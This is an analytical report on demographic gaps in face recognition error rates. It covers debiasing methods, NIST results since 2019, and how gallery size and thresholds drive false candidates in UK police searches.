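These results concern false non-matches, whereas the largest gaps between groups are in false matches. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) traced women's lower accuracy to similarity scores for both different-person and same-person image pairs. The difference in accuracy remained when they trained a network from scratch on equal numbers of men and women.

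### Equal numbers from each race

BUPT-Balancedface is a training set made to reduce racial gaps in accuracy. It contains 7,000 people from each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, and about 1.3 million images in total. Racial Faces in the Wild, its companion test set, has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each group.

Gwilliam and colleagues used the two sets to test whether training on equal numbers of people from each race gives equal accuracy across races. They trained ArcFace on 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that five of these networks judged correctly (guessing would score 50%). The last column gives the variance of the four results, which the researchers used to measure inequality.

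| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23% each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| 40% African, 20% each other group | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| 40% Caucasian, 20% each other group | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 16.5 |
| 35% Indian, 25% African, 20% each other group | 72.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 6.9 |

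The network trained on a balanced mix of faces was 9 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. Some unbalanced mixes had smaller gaps, though for different reasons. When African faces made up 40% of the training data, accuracy on African faces rose by almost 3 points, and no other group lost more than 0.4. The last mix in the table has the lowest variance, mainly because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by 2 points. Choosing by variance alone would therefore favor it over the mix that most improved accuracy on African faces.

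The exact ranking of the mixes is not reliable. Among mixes in which each group made up 23% to 30% of the people, the variance ranged from 8.2 to 14.3 with no clear pattern, and the balanced mix was near the top of that range. Each accuracy figure also has a standard error of about 0.6 points because the number of test pairs was limited. The results therefore do not establish that 30% African faces is better than 25%. They better support the conclusion that equal numbers left a large gap, which even twice as many African as Caucasian people did not close.

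One reason may be that the groups' photographs differ in other ways. Gwilliam and colleagues measured how much of each image the face filled. African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in the training set as in the test set, but many of the Asian and Indian training faces were larger. A network might then learn less from them that was useful in the test. Networks trained on a single group are consistent with this explanation:

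| Trained only on | Accuracy on Asian faces | Accuracy on Indian faces |
|---|---|---|
| African faces | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| Asian faces | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian faces | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Indian faces | 68.5% | 75.8% |

A network trained without any Asian faces was more accurate on Asian faces than one trained only on Asian faces, so a group does not always benefit most from its own data. The problem may be the photographs in this particular collection rather than Asian faces as training material in general, since several Chinese developers have avoided raised false match rates for East Asians.

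The number of photographs per person also affects accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per group and 10 photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs of one group, either by adding 5 of each existing person or by adding 1,250 new people. With one exception, adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more than adding new people. Extra photographs of Caucasian people improved accuracy on African faces almost as much as on Caucasian faces, perhaps because the network learned more about how any face changes with pose and light.

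Whether a dataset is balanced also depends on how people are categorized. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether Chinese and Japanese people should count as one group or two, and where people of mixed race belong. A dataset balanced across four broad groups may still include very few Somalis, who had the highest false match rates in NIST's study.

### Larger networks, margins and contrastive losses

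Developers can also change the network or the loss function. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* compares several such methods under the same conditions. The University of Zurich researchers trained every network from scratch and applied one threshold to all groups.

One method gives each ethnic group its own margin. A larger margin forces the network to put more distance between that group's members and everyone else. The researchers tested a version called RamFace, which they rebuilt because its code was not public.

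Their own method, DeSCon, adds a second term to the loss. ArcFace compares each embedding with centres that exist only during training, whereas a working system compares embeddings with each other. The extra term, called a contrastive loss, also compares embeddings with each other, pulling those of the same person together and pushing those of different people apart. DeSCon-Hard, the version that did best overall, pushes each photograph's embedding away from those of the 10 most similar photographs of other people in the same ethnic group. These pairs are the most likely to cause false matches.

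The table gives the Gini coefficient of the groups' false match rates for a smaller and a larger network. A coefficient of 0 means the rates are equal. The researchers trained both networks on BUPT-Balancedface and tested them on VGGFace2, a collection of photographs from the web.

| Method | Gini, smaller network | Gini, larger network | Correct matches, smaller network | Correct matches, larger network |
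|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | 0.79 | 0.87 | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| RamFace | 0.84 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| DeSCon-Hard | 0.77 | 0.80 | 87.2% | 88.0% |

The larger ArcFace network was more accurate than the smaller one but performed less equally across groups. RamFace increased inequality in the smaller network and reduced it in the larger one, which suggests that separate margins need careful tuning. DeSCon-Hard reduced inequality in both networks without lowering overall accuracy, but the improvement was small, and a coefficient near 0.8 still indicates very unequal performance.

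DeSCon-Hard's results look better on Balanced Faces in the Wild, where it reduced the larger network's coefficient from 0.64 to 0.34, but chance has a large effect on that test. The reported coefficients are consistent with a total of only 27 false matches, divided among eight groups. Those for Racial Faces in the Wild are consistent with a total of 11, divided among four groups, and they change in steps of about 0.06, which is the effect of moving one false match to another group. With so few errors, the coefficient would typically be about a third even if all the groups had the same underlying false match rate. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) also warns that only 12 pairs determine the threshold on Racial Faces in the Wild at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

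The same caution applies to the Zurich comparison of balanced and unbalanced training data, because the two training sets also differed in size. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the smaller ArcFace network had a coefficient of 0.44 after training on the balanced set and 0.82 after training on the larger, unbalanced one. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the coefficient was 0.64 in both cases. These results are some evidence that balance reduces gaps in false matches.

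The Zurich researchers did not report error rates for each group, so it is not certain which groups benefited. They set the threshold to produce a fixed false match rate overall, so on a balanced test the total number of false matches can't fall. A lower coefficient therefore means that, on balance, false matches shifted from groups with high rates to groups with low ones. An operator could offset the increase in the low-rate groups by raising the threshold.

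These methods need an ethnicity label for everyone in the training data, but not for the people the system later compares. DeSCon added less than 1% to the training time. The lack of labels is a greater obstacle than the added training time, because the largest public collections, such as WebFace-260M, have no reliable ethnicity labels.

### Removing sex and ethnicity from the embedding

If shared race and sex raise the similarity scores between different people, a developer could try to remove that information. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* recalculated the scores of five commercial algorithms without the score patterns that clustered people by race and sex. Different people of the same race and sex then scored as less similar, but the scores for the same person and for different people also moved closer together, which makes errors more likely.

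Vemury and colleagues later removed such patterns directly from the embeddings of two versions of ArcFace. All five of their measures of fairness improved, even on people whose images they hadn't used to find the patterns. They gave no figures for any loss of accuracy, and their test on new people was small, with 36,864 comparisons that would produce about 37 false matches at the threshold they chose.

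Öztürk and colleagues measured both the benefit and the drawback of a method called TEMPER. They developed it mainly for privacy, because anyone who steals a database of embeddings can infer people's sex and ethnicity from them. TEMPER converts each embedding into a shorter list of numbers. During training, a second program predicts the person's sex or ethnicity from the new list, and TEMPER adjusts the conversion to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. TEMPER is also trained to keep the similarity between two images of the same person unchanged.

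At a fixed overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, removing information about sex reduced the Gini coefficient of men's and women's false match rates from 0.29 to 0.04. Removing information about ethnicity reduced the coefficient for four ethnic groups from 0.30 to 0.12. Before ethnicity was removed, the false match rate for Caucasian people was about a fifth of the rate for Asian people, and afterwards it was about two-thirds.

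False match rates fell within every group, so the worst-off groups benefited. Since the overall false match rate was fixed, a larger share of false matches must have been between people from different groups. But every group also had more false non-matches, in which a system rejects a person's own photograph. After information about sex was removed, the false non-match rate rose from 2.3% for everyone together to 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

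Öztürk and colleagues also show that an embedding that reveals nothing about sex can't identify people perfectly, because if an embedding identifies a person exactly, anyone who knows that person's sex can link it to the embedding. In practice, removing only some of the information about sex may be enough, and the loss of accuracy depends on how much the developer removes.

### Adjusting scores and thresholds

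An operator who can't retrain a network can still normalise its scores, rescaling them so that different groups' distributions line up. In the Zurich comparison on Racial Faces in the Wild, one normalisation method reduced the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.64 to 0.58 with the smaller network, and from 0.88 to 0.70 with the larger one. Correct matches rose by about one percentage point in both cases. The first reduction is equivalent to a single false match moving to another group, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. A second method, FairScoreNormalization, left the coefficient unchanged.

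Using a separate threshold for each group, as in the first section's example, reduces false matches for the group with the highest false match rate without changing other groups' results. However, members of that group then get more false non-matches. NIST's mugshot results suggest that this trade-off would be easier to justify for Black women than for American Indian women.

Either method can go wrong if the system misjudges a person's group. The operator may also have to process data about ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as a special category. Retraining a network avoids this problem, but it changes every embedding, so the operator has to enrol everyone in the gallery again.

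## How far the gaps have narrowed since 2019

Commercial face recognition has become much more accurate since NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms. The gaps in false match rates between demographic groups have changed much less, and only some developers have reduced them consistently.

### Fewer missed matches

According to the Federation of American Scientists, error rates fell between 2020 and 2025 to about a third of their earlier level in NIST's verification test and about a fifth in its mugshot searches. By January 2025, the best verification algorithm missed 0.13% of genuine matches. The best search algorithm missed 0.05% of the people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery gave a false positive.

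Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, illustrates the improvement in accuracy with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one scored the pair so low that 48% of pairs of different people would score at least as high. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave the photographs a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries.

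These gains are reductions in false non-matches. NIST sets each verification algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. A better algorithm therefore has fewer false non-matches in NIST's results, but its false match rates for different groups may be as far apart as before.

An operator can still use the improvement to reduce false matches for everyone by raising the threshold. By March 2026, the best algorithm for mugshots missed only about 1 in 500 genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million, which is 30 times stricter than NIST's usual setting. If every group's false match rate fell 30-fold, a rate of 1 in 50 would become 1 in 1,500, but the ratio between groups would stay the same.

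### Verification gaps in the current results

NIST last updated its table of demographic gaps in verification in March 2025. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms have changed but the disparities remain.

NIST gives detailed rates for one algorithm, from the biometrics company Innovatrics. The algorithm falsely matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is about 220 times the first. In the 2019 study, Imperial College London's algorithm had almost exactly the same false match rate for Nigerian women over 65, at the same overall target. Two algorithms can't establish a trend, but they show that a large gap can still be found.

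Sex and age account for much of that 220-fold difference. For men aged 20 to 35 alone, a chart in Grother's talk gives the Innovatrics algorithm a false match rate of 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana, so the largest of these gaps is about 15-fold. (The chart's figure for young Polish men differs from the 1 in 16,000 above, so these ratios are approximate.)

The Federation averaged the gaps of the ten best-performing systems in the March 2025 table:

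| Groups compared | Average ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

For each algorithm, NIST calculates the ratio between two regions as a geometric mean over ten combinations of age and sex, so one unusual group can't dominate it. Multiplying the average effects of region, age and sex implies that an older West African woman would have about 300 times the false match rate of a young Eastern European man. The top-performing system's false match rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or about 1 in 50 compared with 1 in 15,000.

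In 2019, false match rates typically differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between regions and by a factor of 2 to 5 between women and men. The averages for the ten best systems in 2025 are within both ranges. The comparison is loose because the algorithms are different and the 2019 ranges cover many algorithms rather than ten, but it gives no sign that the developers of the most accurate systems have solved the problem.

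### Searches in which the gaps nearly disappear

The results for identification are more varied. In its current test, NIST searches a gallery of about 350,000 people for matches to photos of about 654,000 people, some of whom are in the gallery. It divides the people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia). For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false positive.

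With one algorithm, no group's false positive rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, so at most about 0.6% of searches for people who were not in the gallery returned someone else in any group. At the other extreme, the 200-fold gap mentioned earlier means that about 40% of such searches for East Asian women returned someone else.

The mix of people in the gallery affects these figures. NIST therefore also estimates an "implied" false match rate by dividing a group's false positive identification rate by the number of its members in the gallery. Applying this method to the two gaps that NIST highlights changes them considerably:

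| Group | Women in the gallery | False positives, relative to Eastern European women | Implied false match rate, relative to Eastern European women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European women | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asian women | 94,115 | 200 | about 60 |
| West African women | 10,675 | 19 | about 50 |

West African women had fewer false positives partly because the gallery contained few of them. In a gallery with as many West African as East Asian women, the two groups might have almost equally high false positive rates. NIST's implied rates for West African women are about 4 to 60 times the rate for Eastern European women, depending on the algorithm. The method assumes that false matches between groups are negligible, which is reasonable here because the four regions are far apart.

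NIST says most search algorithms compare the probe with each gallery image separately, so their verification gaps carry over to searches. A significant minority work differently, and some of these adjust their scores using the other faces in the gallery. In an invented example from NIST, adjustment changes the three highest scores from 9.8, 6.6 and 6.0 to 10.0, 5.0 and 4.8, so the face that stands out remains a strong match and the others become weaker ones.

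This adjustment could narrow a gap between groups. If an algorithm gives different East Asian women's faces similarity scores that are too high, a search for an East Asian woman who isn't in the gallery might return high scores for hundreds of women who are. None would stand out, so the adjustment could push them all below the threshold. Other algorithms index the gallery, and NIST suggests that this may also affect false positive rates and demographic gaps.

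This kind of adjustment probably works less well when the gallery has few similar faces to compare against. So a buyer can't assume that an algorithm with similar results across groups in NIST's gallery would also have similar results across groups on a small watchlist with a different mix of people.

Developers advertise their results in this test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches using visa and border photographs. It also claimed to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives, but gave no figure.

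### Successive versions from the same developers

A new algorithm may have smaller gaps than an old one simply because a different company made it, so the Federation tracked each company separately. The 20 best-performing systems in the March 2025 table came from 12 companies, and the Federation kept the eight that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated the correlation between time and the three ratios: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and older to younger people.

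All three ratios fell over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. SenseTime was among the most accurate companies, which is good evidence that a developer can improve accuracy without reducing the gaps.

It is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole is improving. If each ratio were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, about one company in eight would reduce all three by chance. Three out of eight is more than that, but not by enough to rule out luck. A correlation also measures how steadily a ratio changed, not by how much. A steady fall from 30 to 29 would give a correlation close to −1, and so would a steady fall from 30 to 3.

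Algorithms from the German developer Cognitec produced the most false matches for West African women aged 65 and over. This group's false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST holds the overall false match rate at a fixed target, so the fall is a real improvement for this group and not just the result of a stricter threshold. But 0.5% is still more than 160 times that target. Cognitec says the version it sold in 2025 is better still.

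People benefit from a new version of an algorithm only if the operator installs it. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before they stopped using it. The UK's national police database was still running Cognitec's 2020 software when the National Physical Laboratory tested it (see the next section).

### Why one developer reports a ratio of 1.5

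Some in the industry think NIST's figures overstate the problem. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds differences of about a factor of 1.5 between racial groups. The Federation doesn't name the company, but Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* identifies Klare as the head of Rank One.

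Klare gave this figure in a private communication, and the Federation does not say which error, groups or threshold it refers to. If it refers to false non-matches, it doesn't conflict with NIST's results, since NIST also finds small gaps there. Rank One is one of the three companies whose ratios fell consistently, so its gaps may be smaller than the average for the top ten. But if the figure refers to false matches, the difference between 1.5 and 23 needs explaining.

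Wrong names are one possible explanation, since recording the same person under two names inflates a group's false match rate. The Federation notes that such errors may be more common in some countries' records. If Eastern Europeans had a false match rate of 4 in 100,000, and the true rate for West Africans were 1.5 times as high, the West African rate would be 6 in 100,000. For the measured West African rate to be 23 times the Eastern European rate, or 92 in 100,000, another 86 in every 100,000 pairs of supposedly different West Africans would have to show the same person.

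A group with 2,000 photographs has about 2 million possible pairs, so this would require about 1,700 duplicates. Even if the database listed everyone in the group twice, there would be only 1,000. But in a group with only 100 photographs, four or five duplicates would be enough. Wrong names could therefore badly distort the results for a small group, such as women over 65 from one country, but they are unlikely to explain a gap across a whole region.

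Wrong names would also affect every algorithm tested on the same photographs, so they can't explain why Cognitec's rate for older West African women fell by three-quarters, or why some algorithms have much larger gaps than others.

Twins also produce high scores between different people, but how common they are doesn't fit the pattern either. Grother reports that identical twins make up 0.7% of people in the US, 0.5% in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia.

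NIST's use of birthplace is a more plausible explanation. Its test compares people born in the same region, while an American company is more likely to see differences between Black and white Americans. An algorithm may score two Black Americans as less similar than two West Africans, partly because many Black Americans have mixed ancestry. In the 2019 mugshot results, Imperial's algorithm made about ten times as many false matches for Black women as for white men, a difference far smaller than its largest gaps between countries. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries, as the Federation points out, and this could affect scores independently of people's faces.

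Small groups also make the ratios less certain, especially extreme ones such as the 358-fold gap, which compares just two of NIST's 50 groups. The 23-fold average is less affected because it draws on all ages and both sexes. But averaging over ten systems removes less noise than averaging over ten independent tests would, since NIST tests all the systems on the same people.

Klare's figure and NIST's could therefore each be correct for a different population. A ratio of 1.5 may be closer to what happens in practice for a company whose customers search mostly American faces, but it would be a poor estimate for an immigration agency that checks travellers from West Africa.

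### General-purpose AI models as face matchers

For the benchmark mentioned earlier, Öztürk and colleagues had nine freely available multimodal models, which accept both images and text, rate pairs of faces. All were fairly small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the study did not cover the much larger models that leading AI companies sell. The researchers excluded one model because it gave only two different scores.

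The models did not consistently show the gaps usually seen in face recognition algorithms. On IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of public figures, five of the eight remaining models had their highest error rate for Caucasian people. On Racial Faces in the Wild, all eight had their highest error rate for African people, and seven had their lowest for Asian people. The table shows the two most accurate models on IJB-C, of which only FaceLLM-8B is specialised for faces.

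| Model and test | African | East Asian or Asian | Caucasian | South Asian or Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, IJB-C | 4.7% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, IJB-C | 6.3% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| FaceLLM-8B, Racial Faces in the Wild | 35% | 21% | 28% | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Racial Faces in the Wild | 40% | 24% | 35% | 34% |

Both models were far less accurate on the second test, which has harder pairs and an average of only 3.6 images per person, compared with about 20 in IJB-C. The models' scores for single pairs of images are erratic, so averaging over more images helps. The reversal for Caucasian and African faces may therefore reflect how each collection was put together as much as the models themselves.

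The error rates in the table also use a separate threshold for each group, set so that its false match and false non-match rates are equal. With one threshold for everyone, FaceLLM-8B's results on Racial Faces in the Wild imply a false match rate of about 60% for the worst-off ethnic group and 13% for the best-off.

Differences between the sexes were smaller. On IJB-C, seven of the eight models had higher error rates for women than for men, but FaceLLM-8B's rates were close, at 5.4% for women and 4.8% for men.

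On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B's false match rates for different ethnic groups differed by a factor of 1.5 at the threshold where its overall false match and false non-match rates were equal, at about 5%. When the researchers raised the threshold to reduce the overall false match rate to 1%, the factor rose to 4.9. At 0.1%, they could not calculate a meaningful ratio because at least one group had almost no false matches. The sample included only about 670 comparisons between African people, too few to measure such a low rate. NIST measures its ratios at an overall false match rate of 0.003%, so the smaller ratios in this benchmark do not show that multimodal models have smaller gaps between groups than the algorithms NIST tests.

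## How galleries and thresholds produce false candidates in police searches

Because a police search compares one face with thousands or millions of others, even a tiny false match rate can put an innocent person on the candidate list in most searches. How often this happens depends on the algorithm, who is in the gallery, whom the police search for and where they set the threshold. In the UK, police chiefs raised the threshold for the national database in 2024 to reduce bias, then lowered it a month later.

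### From one comparison to a whole search

If everyone in the gallery belongs to one group, the second section's formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) becomes 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where n is the number of photographs and f is the false match rate. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. When n × f is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is almost equal to n × f, because two false matches in one search are very unlikely, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the rate. The table shows how the FPIR grows with gallery size when the false match rate is one in a million.

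| Photographs in the gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 19 million | 19 | almost 100% |

The last gallery is about the size of the UK's Police National Database. To limit false positives to one in ten searches of that database, the police would need a false match rate of about 1 in 180 million, more than 5,000 times stricter than the setting NIST uses in its verification test.

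With several groups in the gallery, the approximation for someone from group i becomes

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ nⱼ × FMRᵢⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of gallery photographs from group j and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between groups i and j. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two women in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons and two men in 1 of every 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man.

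| Person searched for | Matches with women | Matches with men | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Man | 0 | 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 | 0.8% |

The exact formula gives 18% for women, so the approximation is already slightly off at this level. A search for a woman is 25 times as likely to give a false positive as a search for a man. The false match rate is 100 times as high for women, but the gallery contains four times as many men, which reduces the gap.

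The number of false positives also depends on who police search for. If they search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, they can expect about 200 false positives for the women and 8 for the men. The two totals would be about equal only if women made up around 4% of the people searched for.

In a police search, a false positive mostly threatens the person whose gallery photograph comes up. That person's risk depends on the number of searches and the false match rate, but not on the size of the gallery. In NIST's example, 1,000 searches for women would give each woman in the gallery about a 1% chance of coming up falsely, while 1,000 searches for men would give each man a 0.01% chance. Each woman's risk is therefore 100 times each man's, even though searches for women produce false positives only 25 times as often. Enlarging a gallery does expose each new person to all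 later searches.

### When the formula fails

The sum in the formula is the average number of false matches per search. This holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but the share of searches with at least one false match may then be much lower than the sum. An average of 0.2 could mean one false match in 20% of searches or ten false matches in 2% of them. The second pattern is more likely if some probes resemble many people, or if the gallery holds several photographs of the same lookalike. If the sum exceeds 1, it can't be the share of searches with a false match.

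The formula also does not hold for algorithms that adjust their scores to the rest of the gallery or that search an index, both described in the previous section. NIST notes that with an index, the false positive rate may stay flat as the gallery grows.

Even where the formula holds, a false match rate measured on portraits may be wrong for stills from a security camera.

### Why a search without a threshold always returns someone

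Police seldom set a threshold. Without one, the software returns the most similar photographs in the gallery, however weak the resemblance, so every search for someone absent from the gallery produces false candidates. NIST notes that investigators can rule out these candidates by comparing the photographs or using other information about the case.

Police have a good reason to search without a threshold, because a threshold can exclude the right person if the photograph is poor or old, while a ranked list may still include them. NIST expects ranked-list searches to miss hardly anyone who is in the gallery, unless the photographs are poor or the person has aged.

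Without a threshold, a search of a larger gallery returns the same number of candidates, but the false ones look more like the person in the probe, which makes the faces harder for the human reviewer to tell apart. If scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 such scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the highest of 180,000 about 4.5, and the highest of 19 million about 5.4. In the first section's example, two photographs of the same person scored 6 on average, so the closest stranger in a national database could score almost as high as the right person.

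### The test of the UK's national database

UK police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. They compare an image of a suspect from a security camera, a phone or social media with custody photographs. The system lists the most similar photographs, and an operator checks any match before passing it to the investigating officers, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST. The gallery holds more than 19 million photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. It includes many people who were never charged with a crime. Campaigners quoted in Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* put the number of innocent people in the hundreds of thousands.

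The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software that runs these searches. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. Some of the photographs were evenly lit portraits like those taken in custody. Others were selfies or ordinary pictures from phones and cameras, taken indoors and outdoors.

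The gallery consisted of about 180,000 custody photographs held by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The gallery also contained a portrait of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But the photographs were easy to match. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none of the images came from a security camera. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often a real search misses someone.

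The researchers then applied five thresholds. The table's second column shows the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the gallery. The other columns show false positive rates when the person was not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
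| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An average rate for an ethnic group can hide differences between men and women. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black people came almost entirely from women, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate (5.3%, compared with 3.0% for women), though that difference could be due to chance.

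Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is for a threshold of 0.8, and it is very uncertain. The 0.04% rate for white people amounts to less than one of the roughly 1,600 searches run for them. Its standard error is as large as the rate, as would happen if every error came from one person. A few more errors among the white women would have cut the ratio to 20 or less.

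The gap is clear. The ratio between Black and white women was 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 5 at 0.7, and both figures are based on far more errors. As in the first section's bell-curve example, a stricter threshold raised the ratio but shrank the absolute gap, from 57 percentage points at 0.7 to about 1 point at 0.85.

The strictest threshold, 0.9, removed all false positives but created a gap in how often the software returned the right person. It did so in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83.0%. A setting that protects Black women in the gallery from false positives would therefore make the police more likely to miss Black men they are looking for. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 avoided most of both problems.

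At a threshold of 0.8, volunteers aged 42 and over had a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29, whereas NIST found more false matches among older people. The make-up of the gallery may partly explain the difference. Half of its photographs showed people between 22 and 40, while the oldest quarter covered ages spanning more than three decades, so a search for a 60-year-old had fewer people of a similar age to match.

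### Applying the results to the full database

The real gallery is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If it had the same mix of people and the software compared each photograph separately, the false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. The test produced no false positives at 0.9, but with only 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the real gallery under the same assumptions.

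False positive rates differed between groups at four of the five thresholds tested, and the fifth might well produce false positives in a gallery of 19 million. When the Home Office published the results, it said that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", which is a milder description than the test supports.

The real gallery also isn't balanced. If its photographs mirrored the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites for 2021/22, white men would make up 69% of the photographs from the three ethnic groups and Black women 1%. Scaling up the test's results at a threshold of 0.7, a search for a white man who isn't in the database would return about 38 false candidates on average, and a search for a Black woman about 8. This reverses the order found in the test because the gallery would contain so many more white men.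 But each Black woman in the gallery would still be about 14 times as likely to come up in a search for another Black woman as each white man would be in a search for another white man. Which group seems worse off depends on whether one counts false candidates per search or the risk to each person enrolled.

In a similar calculation, the laboratory kept the balanced gallery but weighted the searches to match arrests, then worked out who would appear as the top false candidate.

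| Group | Share of searches | Share of top false candidates, no threshold | Share of top false candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Without a threshold, Asian men made up 19% of the top candidates but 7% of the people searched for. At least 12% of all searches must therefore have returned an Asian man as the top candidate for someone from another group. NIST's simplifying assumption that people from different groups never match would be wrong here.

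The laboratory's figures support its conclusion that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than algorithmic bias. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 9% when the mix of searches reflected arrests. But 9% is still nine times their share of the searches, so the algorithm still has an effect when the mix is realistic.

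With equal numbers of searches and no threshold, each group's share of the top candidates was between 13% and 20%, close to an even split. The shares are nearly equal because, without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a false candidate, whereas only about a third did at a threshold of 0.7. Removing the threshold therefore doesn't make searches fairer in any useful sense.

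### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

A review by the National Physical Laboratory found that wrong matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs learned of this bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

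Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and one complaint in the documents was that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed its decision the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters what threshold the system now uses.

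A possible match may be wrong, so the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 excluded only about 8% of the correct matches. If the police lost the same share, at most about 15% of their searches would have found the right person before the change, and about 40% would have returned only innocent people. Most of the leads the forces complained of losing would then have been false.

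But real probes are often much worse than the photographs in the test, so a strict threshold might also remove many correct matches, which would justify the forces' complaint. To decide between these explanations, the police would need to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person.

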